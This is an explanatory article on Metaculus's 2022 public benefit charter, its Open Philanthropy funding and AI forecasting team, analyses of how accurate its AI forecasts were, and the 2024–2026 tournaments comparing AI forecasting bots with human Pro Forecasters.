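# Metaculus's 2022 public benefit charter, AI forecasting team and funding, and what followed

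## What Metaculus was and what it promised in 2022

Metaculus is a website where people publish probabilities for future events and receive scores for their accuracy. Its users forecast elections, epidemics, wars and the progress of artificial intelligence, and the site combines their answers into a public forecast on each question. In 2022, Metaculus Inc., the company behind the site, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. That year it also became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names public benefits that the directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests, and announced a team dedicated to forecasting AI.

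### How the platform works

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus in 2015 with Max Wainwright, a data scientist. Aguirre had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of technologies such as AI.

Metaculus asks each user for a probability, whereas a prediction market takes its forecast from the price at which traders buy and sell shares in an outcome. Every Metaculus question has resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. Some are simple. "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" resolved as No when the rate fell below 5%. Another question asked whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022, and its criteria set a threshold of 100 soldiers. Some troops did enter, probably more than 100, but the site's administrators had no clear evidence of the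 number, so they resolved the question as Ambiguous and nobody received a score for it.

The site combines individual forecasts into a single figure, the community prediction. This is a median of each person's latest forecast, with newer forecasts counting for more. When the forecasts are ranked from oldest to newest, the one in position *n* has a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 100 forecasters, about ten have to post or update before the figure moves much. In an example from Metaculus' *FAQ*, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins at 20%, and the median drops to 60%. Bailey then withdraws, and it drops to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts.

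Scores depend on the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A baseline score compares the forecaster with an impartial baseline. A peer score compares the forecaster's logarithmic score, which rises with the logarithm of that probability, to other people's on the same question. A peer score above zero means the forecaster did better than the others. If the event in the example happens, Alex ends the five days with a peer score of +96 and Cedar with −106.

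Metaculus calculated that its community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so a perfect forecaster gets 0 and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Metaculus therefore had a measurable record of accuracy before the events of 2022, though the score doesn't measure whether anyone used the forecasts.

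### Funding before 2022

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus a $100,000 contract for work on forecasting the future of machine learning. Carl Shulman, an outside adviser, recommended the contract, which was part of Open Philanthropy's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Under a separate contract, Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Hypermind $121,124 to collaborate with Metaculus on a tournament about AI development. The tournament's questions were to cover computing hardware, benchmark performance, research trends and economic impact.

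A larger sum came in 2021 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. *May-August 2021*, a report by the fund's managers (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021), describes two grants totalling $308,043, which together supported six members of staff, or 3.15 full-time posts. The first, of $234,543, was mainly for salaries. Metaculus was likely to use it for about ten tournaments on subjects such as biosecurity, animal welfare and AI, and for tools to help decision-makers interpret forecasts. The second, of $73,500, paid for a question writer for a year and $20,000 in prizes. Michael Aird assessed the application but did not vote on it. He was collaborating with Metaculus on a tournament at the time.

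Under the first grant, Metaculus was also expected to conduct and publish an annual survey of its own impact. The idea of a yearly public account therefore predated the charter by about a year.

### The new mission and the $5.5 million grant

In May 2022 Gaia Dempsey, Metaculus's chief executive, announced that the company's new mission was to build "epistemic infrastructure" to help people everywhere understand, forecast and navigate the world's hardest and most serious problems. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge, and in practice the infrastructure was the forecasting platform and the services around it. In *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*, Dempsey described the mission statement as a widening of the company's scope.

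Open Philanthropy awarded the $5.5 million the same month, according to *Metaculus* (2022), an entry in the grants database of Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. Metaculus announced the grant on 28 July. The grant was 55 times the size of the 2019 contract and about 18 times the two Infrastructure Fund grants combined.

The grant's formal purpose was to improve Metaculus's forecasting platform and services. Open Philanthropy expected that the money would give it, its grantees and "many others" better tools for planning in its priority areas, such as "extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens". It placed the grant within its work on global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could seriously harm humanity as a whole.

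Metaculus could meet the grant's formal purpose by becoming more accurate or more popular, but Open Philanthropy's reason for funding it would hold only if people planning against catastrophic risks used the improved site. Open Philanthropy published no measure of this use with the grant, and it put its own planning first among the things that stood to benefit. It recommended further platform grants of $3 million in 2023 (Good Ventures, *Metaculus*, 2023) and $2.75 million in 2024 (Good Ventures, *Metaculus*, 2024).

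Between the award of the grant and its public announcement, Metaculus began looking for someone to run its AI work. *Metaculus is seeking experienced leaders, researchers & operators for high-impact roles* (christian, 2022), posted by a staff member on 10 July, advertised for an AI Forecasting Lead to develop "a comprehensive AI forecasting agenda". The timing suggests that the grant made the position possible, but neither the advertisement nor the grant description connects the two, and the grant description does not require Metaculus to set up an AI team.

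### The public benefit charter

Metaculus announced its change of status on 12 September 2022, in a post by Dempsey that also celebrated the millionth prediction on the site. Dempsey presented the new status as formal recognition of a purpose the company already had, given its work with non-profits, foundations, public agencies and academics. The charter now contained three commitments:

- to help the communities of forecasters and forecasting researchers to grow, learn and develop;
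- to support "stakeholders who are serving the public good" by informing their decisions;
- to give the public more access to information about forecasts of public interest.

Dempsey added that the Metaculus team would report on these commitments every year.

They are so broad that almost any active, free forecasting site would make some progress on the first and third. Dempsey wrote that Metaculus was already meeting all of them. It gave aggregate forecasts to the public and to partners in government and the non-profit sector, ran a forum where forecasters could practise and learn, and shared data and worked on research with academics. The charter therefore committed Metaculus to continue its existing work, and set no target that it had yet to reach.

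The second commitment is the most demanding because it concerns what happens outside the website. Judging whether Metaculus has kept it would require knowing who received a forecast, what decision they faced and whether the forecast made any difference, information that page views and prediction counts don't provide.

### What the law requires, and who can enforce it

Metaculus's state of incorporation is not established. Directors' duties at a US company are governed by the law of the state where it is incorporated, so the exact rules that bind Metaculus are not established either. Neither Dempsey's announcement nor Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025) names the state. The competition rules specify California law and courts in San Francisco for disputes with participants, but a company incorporated in another state can do the same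 in its contracts.

Many US companies incorporate in Delaware, and its law shows how public benefit corporations usually work, although other states differ in the details. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a company must name one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation, commonly known as its charter. The directors must then balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefits in the charter.

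The duty to "balance" leaves directors a lot of room. A director meets it by making an informed decision, without a personal conflict of interest, that a person of sound judgment could approve. For example, if a forecasting company could sell a set of forecasts to a private client, its directors could choose to publish them for free instead. They could also choose to sell them, provided they had properly considered the matter. The law protects directors who put the public benefit ahead of profit, but it rarely requires them to do so.

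Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over the balancing duty. (For a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less.) The directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries as such. If Metaculus is a Delaware company, its forecasters could not sue for neglect of the forecasting community, and a government agency could not sue for a lack of useful forecasts. A grant would not let Open Philanthropy sue either, unless it also held enough shares. Open Philanthropy's practical influence lay in deciding whether to give more money.

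Some of Metaculus's employees may have held shares. In November 2022, *[job] Metaculus has new software roles* (dschwarz, 2022) advertised engineering jobs that came with equity as well as salaries. Dan Schwarz, who posted it, was the new chief technology officer and would co-found the AI forecasting company FutureSearch the following year. Small holdings would count towards the 2% threshold only if enough of their owners acted together.

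Delaware also requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must include the board's objectives for promoting the public benefits, the standards for measuring progress, the facts about how the company has performed against those standards, and its own assessment of how well it has done. The company need not share the report with anyone else, but its charter or bylaws can set stricter terms, such as more frequent reports, publication or third-party certification.

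Metaculus therefore promised to report more often than Delaware law requires. It is less clear whether that promise is legally binding. Dempsey wrote that the three commitments were in the charter and that the team would report on them annually, but did not say whether the charter itself requires the reports or whether they would be public. Because Metaculus announced the promise publicly, the public could reasonably expect to see something, even if the promise is not legally enforceable.

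### The AI forecasting team

In the September post, Dempsey named biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI as Metaculus's four main areas of focus. The rest of the post dealt only with AI. Dempsey called the future of "transformative AI", meaning systems powerful enough to change society profoundly, one of the most important challenges of the time, and wrote that Metaculus was building a dedicated team to help people through it.

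The team's first member was Lawrence Phillips, a senior machine learning engineer at Metaculus, who became AI Forecasting Lead, the position the company had advertised in July. Phillips was preparing an operational and growth plan for the next year and was to publish "a detailed roadmap in the near future". Dempsey also announced three vacancies and said more would follow soon.

ChristianWilliams (2022) described the jobs in a hiring post of 18 October, *Metaculus is building a team dedicated to AI forecasting*. The machine learning engineer would organise Metaculus's analyses of AI, make them easier to search and keep the underlying data up to date. The engineer would also build models to forecast "an enormous set of questions concerning the trajectory of AI". This was ambitious because models might cover many more questions than a crowd, which can give proper attention to only a limited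 number at once.

The research analyst would write questions, help to run tournaments and coordinate the Pro Forecasters, people with strong records whom Metaculus pays to forecast on selected questions. (In a review of 2022, Dempsey counted more than 30 recruits to that programme.) The analyst would also study ideas about AI's future and share what the forecasts showed with AI researchers, other forecasters and "key decision makers". Of the three job descriptions, only this one included getting forecasts to people outside research and forecasting.

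The third hire, a quantitative research analyst, would use models to anticipate the development of AI and its effects on the world. The analyst would also test theories about what drives AI progress, so that people could compare them with numbers, and would improve Metaculus's ability to make decisions about AI.

The plan covered most of the steps from data to forecast to audience and assigned work to particular positions, but it gave much less detail about results. Neither Dempsey nor the hiring post gave a number of questions, a date for the first forecasts or the name of any organisation waiting for them. The roadmap was one of the more important promises of that autumn because it was the obvious place for these details.

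The charter's three commitments do not mention AI or catastrophic risk. The AI plans appeared in Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant, the list of focus areas and the announcement of the AI team. Metaculus's management could therefore change its focus areas or close the AI team without amending the charter. It could also run an excellent AI team and still break its word by failing to report on the three commitments, so the company's AI work and its record on the charter have to be judged separately.

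Open Philanthropy explained what it believed its grant would achieve, but the published description of the grant contains no promise by Metaculus to reduce extreme risks or to change any particular decision. It is still fair to ask whether the grant achieved what Open Philanthropy hoped, because that was the stated reason for spending $5.5 million.

### Promises open to checking

- Metaculus would report every year on its three charter commitments.
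- Phillips would publish a detailed roadmap for the AI forecasting work.
- Metaculus would hire a machine learning engineer, a research analyst and a quantitative research analyst for the AI team, with more roles to follow.
- The team would use models to forecast a very large set of AI questions, and would help to run forecasting tournaments.
- The team would share its findings with AI researchers, forecasters and key decision makers.
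- Metaculus would conduct and publish an annual impact survey, one of the planned uses of its 2021 funding.
- Open Philanthropy, its grantees and others would gain better tools for planning against extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. This was the funder's expectation, and Metaculus did not itself guarantee it.

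## The AI team's work and departures, 2022 to 2024

Metaculus grew quickly after the grant. In a letter reviewing 2022, Dempsey wrote that the company had doubled its headcount that year and built new teams for leadership, AI forecasting, engineering and design. Dempsey did not give the teams' sizes.

Metaculus filled at least one of the three AI jobs it had advertised. Will Aldred signed an article in May 2023 as AI Forecasting Research Analyst, a job that included sharing findings with decision makers. It is unclear whether Metaculus hired a machine learning engineer or a quantitative research analyst, because no names have been found for either job. No published version of Phillips's roadmap has been found, and Dempsey does not mention the roadmap in the letter. Phillips may still have published one, or written one for internal use.

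The letter's list of research for 2022 has one item specifically about AI. Metaculus and the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, examined the nuclear relationship between the United States and China, especially the use of AI in nuclear command and control systems. Their report combined the views of nuclear and policy experts with those of Pro Forecasters. While at Metaculus, Schwarz put together a page of 50 key AI forecasts.

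### Forecasting Our World in Data

Some of Metaculus's longest-range AI forecasts came from the Forecasting Our World in Data tournament, which opened in October 2022. Our World in Data is an online publisher of statistics on global problems and progress. Metaculus chose 30 of the publisher's measures and asked forecasters to predict each one's value 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead, with the longest forecasts reaching 2122. Two were directly about AI: total annual investment in AI companies, and the most computation used in a large AI training run. Another was the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer. Most of the others, such as carbon dioxide emissions and the number of chickens slaughtered for meat, had little to do with AI.

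Anyone could forecast on all 30 questions. Nearly 20 Pro Forecasters also forecast privately on 20 of them, including the three on AI and computing, and explained their reasoning in comments. The public crowd was typically not much larger than the professional group. The public questions attracted 19 forecasters on average, and at least ten Pros answered each of theirs.

The public tournament offered $8,000 for accurate forecasts of 2023, $8,000 for accurate forecasts of 2025 and $4,000 for good comments on the later years. Paying for comments made sense because nobody can score a forecast for 2122 until then, but it meant that forecasters had no prize for accuracy on the later years.

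In its report on the tournament, Metaculus wrote that forecasters expected the world of 2122 to have 8 or 9 billion people and much higher productivity, with advanced AI contributing heavily to economic growth. Metaculus argued that its forecasters considered possibilities that traditional sources often leave out, such as existential risks and sudden technological change. But it acknowledged that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, and that Our World in Data would want to know whether a forecast came from extrapolation, intuition or calculation.

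The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded this project. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. When a reader asked whether the prizes were safe, Metaculus replied that winners would receive them. The tournament was part of Metaculus's work on AI in this period, but it did not result directly from Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million. The AI team's role in it, if any, is unclear.

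### How accurate the AI forecasts were

In March 2023 an outside analysis found that Metaculus did worse on some AI questions than on its questions overall. Critics put the community prediction's Brier score at 0.237 on a small set of AI questions, close to the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. Metaculus responded on 30 May with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023), by Aldred, research scientist Peter Mühlbacher, and Peter Scoblic, who directed its nuclear risk work.

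Mühlbacher and colleagues analyzed every resolved question in the site's AI categories. The 64 yes-or-no questions had 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and the 88 questions about a number or date had 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. The researchers averaged each question's score over the time it was open, so a forecast that stood for two days counted twice as much as one that stood for one day.

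They scored the second group with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats a forecast of a number as a series of yes-or-no forecasts (will the value be below 10, below 11 and so on) and averages their Brier scores. Lower is better for both scores. They also scored the Metaculus Prediction, a second way of combining forecasts that gives more weight to people with better records and pushes the result towards greater confidence.

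| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 number and date questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Both kinds of forecast beat the baseline. Mühlbacher and colleagues argued that 0.207 is better than it looks, because even an ideal forecaster scores badly on uncertain events. If an event has probability *p* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*). For an event with a 40% chance, that is 0.24. They simulated the 64 questions assuming the community's average probabilities were exactly right, and nearly a quarter of the simulations still produced a score worse than 0.207.

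The simulation is weaker evidence than it first appears. It leaves open the possibility that the community was well calibrated, meaning that events it called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still know very little. If 30% of a set of questions resolve as Yes, someone who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21. Mühlbacher and colleagues compared the community only with constant answers of 50% and with random guesses, neither of which takes into account how often questions resolve as Yes. Of the 45 yes-or-no questions counted in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, an earlier analysis, 41 were about whether a development would occur by a given date. There is no reason to expect such questions to split evenly between Yes and No.

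The result for questions about numbers and dates is firmer. Mühlbacher and colleagues resampled the questions to see how much the score could vary by chance, and the score was as bad as the baseline in less than 0.1% of the resamples.

Metaculus's forecasts were still weaker on AI than on its questions overall. Schwarz later compared the Metaculus Prediction's score of 0.182 on AI with about 0.11 across all topics. Mühlbacher and colleagues suspected that AI questions are simply harder, which is plausible but difficult to test. They also warned that their sample mixed technical progress with company strategy, legislation, funding and the popularity of research fields. A good average across these topics does not guarantee a good forecast on any one of them.

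Two months later Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy published a less favourable assessment, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). It examined the tournament that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, in which 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which higher is better and zero is the result of spreading probability evenly over the whole range. The Metaculus Prediction averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 across all the site's resolved questions about numbers and dates. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance", although nobody else had thoroughly checked the work.

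The two verdicts may differ partly because of the choice of score. CRPS limits the penalty for any one mistake, while a logarithmic score can become arbitrarily bad when a forecaster is confident and wrong. In a discussion below the May article, a co-author acknowledged that the community had been overconfident on the AI questions about numbers and dates where it did worst.

Prieto also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the tournament as a whole showed no bias. For someone planning against risks from AI, the benchmark errors matter more than the average, because the systems' measured abilities improved faster than forecasters expected. Prieto doubted that some of the other measures were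 relevant to AI progress. For instance, many of the supercomputers in the questions about computing mainly run scientific simulations.

### The question on general AI

Metaculus's best-known AI forecasts include the expected date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. Metaculus opened *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) in August 2020. The question needs a stricter definition than the loose one, so its resolution criteria require a single software system that can do all of the following:

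- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human by asking difficult questions and can exchange text, images and audio with it;
- assemble a model car from instructions, using robotic equipment;
- score highly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects;
- score highly on APPS, a set of programming problems.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* recorded the largest known shift in the forecast, in which the median date moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in one year. The 2026 in the headline refers to a separate question with easier criteria. By February 2025 the median was April 2030. At the end of October 2025 it was June 2033, according to a list of related forecasts on the page of a question by Anthony (2020). A copy saved by the Longterm Wiki on 15 March 2026 gives September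 2032.

The latest known median, from around the middle of 2026, is 8 November 2030. About 1,900 people had forecast on the question by then, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median may be different in December 2026, but most of the change since 2022 happened in the first big jump, and the median has since moved back and forth within a range of about three years.

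One system has to meet every requirement, so the date depends on the last requirement to be met. An assessment summarised on the Longterm Wiki found that GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, came closest on language and reasoning but were well behind on robotics and programming. An AI could therefore transform office work or research years before the question resolves. A system could also pass all the tests and still lack the independence to replace human workers. The median may therefore be a poor planning guide for risks that don't depend on abilities such as a robot assembling a model car.

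### FutureSearch

Phillips served only briefly as AI Forecasting Lead before founding FutureSearch with Schwarz. A Lifeboat Foundation biography of Schwarz dates the founding to August 2023, eleven months after Metaculus announced Phillips's promotion. That date fits *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (Schwarz, 2024), written in the spring of 2024, in which Schwarz called Phillips "my cofounder" and described the company's first six months. The essay sets out FutureSearch's approach but gives no reason for leaving Metaculus, and neither founder is known to have given one elsewhere.

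Other colleagues followed. An undated FutureSearch staff page lists ten people, six of whom had worked at Metaculus:

- Dan Schwarz, chief technology officer;
- Peter Mühlbacher, research scientist;
- Daniel Hnyk, director of engineering;
- Nikos Bosse, who worked on research strategy;
- Jack Wildman, senior software engineer;
- Tom Liptay, director of forecasting.

They did not all leave together. Liptay was still writing for Metaculus in February 2025 and co-wrote *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* (Molly and Liptay, 2025), which describes a tournament for forecasting bots. Neither Phillips nor Aldred is on the staff page. Metaculus had thus lost the head of its AI team and much of its senior technical staff, but it is unclear whether it appointed another AI lead or closed the team.

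FutureSearch began with a plan much like the one Metaculus had for its machine learning engineer. It would generate large batches of questions, forecast them quickly and keep the answers up to date for clients. Schwarz wrote that the team struggled to get good reasons out of language models, but had more success using them to build simple calculations. For the US government's antitrust case against Apple, for example, the system could look up how often technology companies win such cases and what had happened in earlier suits against Apple. Schwarz came to prefer a few well-explained forecasts to hundreds of bare probabilities, and called Metaculus's page of 50 AI forecasts "provocative but shallow".

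By 2026 FutureSearch was selling a system that did this kind of research on demand. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a test of the system on the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system read more than 200 sources and answered 7% after five minutes, for $8. A rival company's system answered 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster answered 5–10%, depending on how the question was read. The three answers are close, but nobody can check them against the outcome until 2040.

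The AI team's work continued after the departures, but some of it moved to FutureSearch, which Metaculus's charter does not bind. FutureSearch can keep its clients' forecasts private and does not have to report publicly each year on whom it has informed.

### A new chief executive and open-source code

Deger Turan replaced Dempsey as Metaculus's chief executive in 2024. Turan had been president of the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit, and worked there on Talk to the City, software for improving communication between under-resourced communities and government officials. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*, Turan had earlier founded Cerebra Technologies, a company that forecast shifts in public opinion and consumer demand.

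On 5 June 2024 Turan (2024) announced that Metaculus would make its code open source. Turan argued that public-benefit tools need the trust and participation of forecasters, and that outside contributors would bring more ideas and capacity than the company had alone. Metaculus had rewritten nearly all of its application in 2022, and now rewrote the site's code again. Turan had promised the release for the third quarter, and Metaculus announced the finished work on 7 October, a week after the quarter ended. The licence lets anyone, including commercial competitors, build on the code with very few conditions.

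## Testing AI as a forecaster, 2024 to 2026

Metaculus set out in 2022 to forecast the future of AI, and in 2024 it also began measuring how well AI could forecast. On 8 July 2024, a month after Turan announced the open-source plan, Metaculus opened the first of four quarterly contests for forecasting bots, which are programs that research a question and submit a forecast without human help. Each contest offered $30,000 in prizes, for a total of $120,000. According to Metaculus's *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, AI was still much less accurate than humans, but the gap was narrowing and it was important to know how quickly.

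Forecasting is a useful test of language models because the events, such as an election, haven't happened yet. Their outcomes can't be in a model's training data, whereas the answers to an ordinary exam might be.

Open Philanthropy separately recommended a grant of $532,400 for tournaments comparing language models with human forecasters. It chose the project through a call for proposals on testing AI agents at important real-world tasks, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. It is unclear whether this grant also covered the prizes. In February 2026 Metaculus renamed the programme FutureEval and added a continuously updated ranking of AI models.

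### How a tournament works

Metaculus chooses the questions. In 2024 it planned to take them from its quarterly tournament for humans, its regular question feed, variations on existing questions, and statistics that are easy to check, such as US economic indicators. All the questions that year had yes-or-no answers. In 2025 Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament that ran from January to April 2026. Outside developers entered 111 bots, and Metaculus ran more than 60 of its own. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after an hour and a half. The bots submitted their forecasts automatically, on a schedule that would have been hard for a person to keep up with. Developers could improve their bots during the season. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first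 quarter and what petrol would cost in the United States in April.

Ten Pro Forecasters answered a random sample of the same questions, 99 of the 297 that counted. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period, so the Pros had more time to think, but the bots had access to news that was at least as recent.

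Metaculus then compared a team of all ten Pros with a team of ten bots. It chose the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros had not answered. Choosing them on the shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky on those questions. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts for yes-or-no questions, and an average of their probability distributions for questions about numbers.

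Metaculus published the original version of this method in *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024) before all the questions in the first contest had resolved, which made it harder to adjust the test to suit the result. The bot team had nine members in the first contest, one in the second, and ten from 2025 onwards, which matters when comparing seasons.

### How the scoring works

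Metaculus bases the comparison on peer scores. An older copy of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* has the formula:

peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − ln *G*)

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and *G* is the geometric mean of the probabilities the other forecasters gave to it. With only two forecasters, *G* is the other one's probability, so the bot team's score against the Pros is 100 × ln(bot probability ÷ Pro probability). Metaculus calls this a head-to-head score and calculates it from the forecasts in place when the question closes.

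Suppose the bot team's forecast is 60% and the Pros' is 80%. If the event happens, the bot team scores 100 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about −29. If it doesn't, the score uses the probabilities they gave to that outcome, 40% and 20%, and the bot team scores 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about +69. This gain is larger than the possible loss because the Pros were confident and wrong. But if events like this happen 80% of the time, the bot team will lose about 9 points per question on average.

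The formula also agrees with the limits in the current *Scores FAQ*. Metaculus restricts yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the highest possible peer score should be 100 × ln(0.999/0.001). That is 691, the figure Metaculus gives. (The older copy gives 996, which fits a base-2 logarithm and contradicts its own formula.)

### The results against the Pros

The Pros finished ahead in all six comparisons, but their lead was statistically significant in only three.

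| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 0.079 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 (one-sided) | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) | No |
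| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (estimated from the p-value) | 0.935 (two-sided) | No |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two teams were equally good. A one-sided test counts only gaps in the Pros' favour, and a two-sided test counts gaps in either direction.

Metaculus reported a significant win for the Pros over the bots in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, and Molly and Liptay found a smaller lead in the next contest. The lead then grew to 17.7 points in *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) and to 20 in the following quarter. At that stage every Pro was beating every bot.

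Metaculus suggested two reasons: the questions introduced in 2025 were harder for bots, which did especially badly on those with several options, and the Pros had learned to work together. The bots were probably improving too. A simple Metaculus bot using OpenAI's GPT-4o came 4th of 55 in the first contest and 82nd of 96 in the fourth, as developers entered better bots.

By spring 2026, most of the gap between bots and Pros had gone. The confidence intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 don't overlap, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole change, although the two seasons had different questions. It is unclear when the gap narrowed, because the comparisons include no score against Pros for autumn 2025. Metaculus did hold a bot tournament that season, after which 39 developers answered its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*.

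The spring result was close partly because the Pros and the bots had different strengths. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bot team was ahead on numeric questions and behind on the other two types. These groups are small, and only nine questions were multiple-choice.

### Why the gap could still be real

The spring gap between the Pro and bot teams wasn't statistically significant, but the teams may still differ in skill. The results are compatible with the Pro team being almost 5 points better or the bot team being more than 2 points better. Metaculus warned against reading the result as a tie. The Pros' lead wasn't significant in Q4 2024 either, yet they clearly won the next two contests.

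To show that the teams are equal for practical purposes, Metaculus would have to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If future questions vary as much as the spring ones did, narrowing the interval to one point on either side would take about 1,300 shared questions, 13 times as many as in spring.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is no better as evidence of equality because its p-value implies a wider confidence interval. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784).

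The score also depends on which bots are in the team. In summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the top ten. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Someone who buys forecasts from one company may therefore get less accurate forecasts than the headline result suggests. The individual rankings also favoured the Pros, but less in summer, when four of the ten beat every bot, than in spring, when nine did.

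### The projection for simple bots

In a review of its analyses up to May 2026, Metaculus estimated that its own simple bots would reach the Pros' level around June 2027. These bots search for news, give a language model a standard prompt of about 30 lines, and combine five of its answers. The best bot was about 16 peer score points behind the Pros. Metaculus made the estimate by extending a straight line through the scores of successive models.

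The summer result doesn't mean that this happened a year early, because the bot team combined ten of the strongest entries, and developers had built much more elaborate systems around their language models. The developer of GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, said it runs several kinds of research in parallel and reads screenshots of the pages used to settle questions. Metaculus's best simple bot came second in Q2 2025 but 18th in spring 2026. On the 99 questions shared with the Pros, no simple bot was among the top 20 forecasters.

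The projection could therefore still be right about simple bots, although Metaculus called it naive. The trend may not stay linear, and the Pros may also improve because they can use AI in their own research.

### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

AI has done better in other comparisons. In November 2026, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, giving as examples the Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

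The Cup is a seasonal tournament in which people and bots compete on the same questions. An AI from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, behind two humans. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, on 20 August, while the tournament was still running. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had thought a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best humans, but still compared the Cup results to exhibition matches.

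That caution is reasonable. Each Cup had about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, around half as many as the Pros and bots both answered in spring. The winner is also the highest scorer among many entrants, so luck matters more than in a comparison of two teams chosen beforehand. Metaculus's standard tournament rules add up scores and give zero for skipped questions, which favours a program that answers every one. Under a similar rule in the spring bot tournament, FutureSearch had an average score good enough for the top five but answered only 51 questions and finished 41st.

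ForecastBench has far more questions. The first version had 1,000, and its software collects new ones every day from nine sources, including prediction markets, forecasting sites and statistical series, according to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024). AI models are compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published its conclusion, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

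The main weakness of this comparison is that the humans and the current AI systems answered different questions. The superforecasters took part once, in 2024, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* includes the objection that each adjustment adds uncertainty. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment added that many of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend on data that a computer can easily look up. It also suspected that some systems mostly copy market prices. Good Judgment provides forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial reason to be sceptical, but the institute's comparison does have these features.

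The verdicts differ less than their wording suggests. De Neufville explains that "parity" on ForecastBench means the two groups are statistically indistinguishable. Metaculus's bot and Pro teams were also statistically indistinguishable in spring and summer 2026, though Metaculus headlined both results "Pros Beat Bots". Its comparison is the fairest of the three because both sides answered the same questions and Metaculus chose the bots based on other questions. It supports the claim that a team of the best bots is now close to a team of Pros on short-term questions, but not yet the claim that AI is better.

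### What the programme offers researchers

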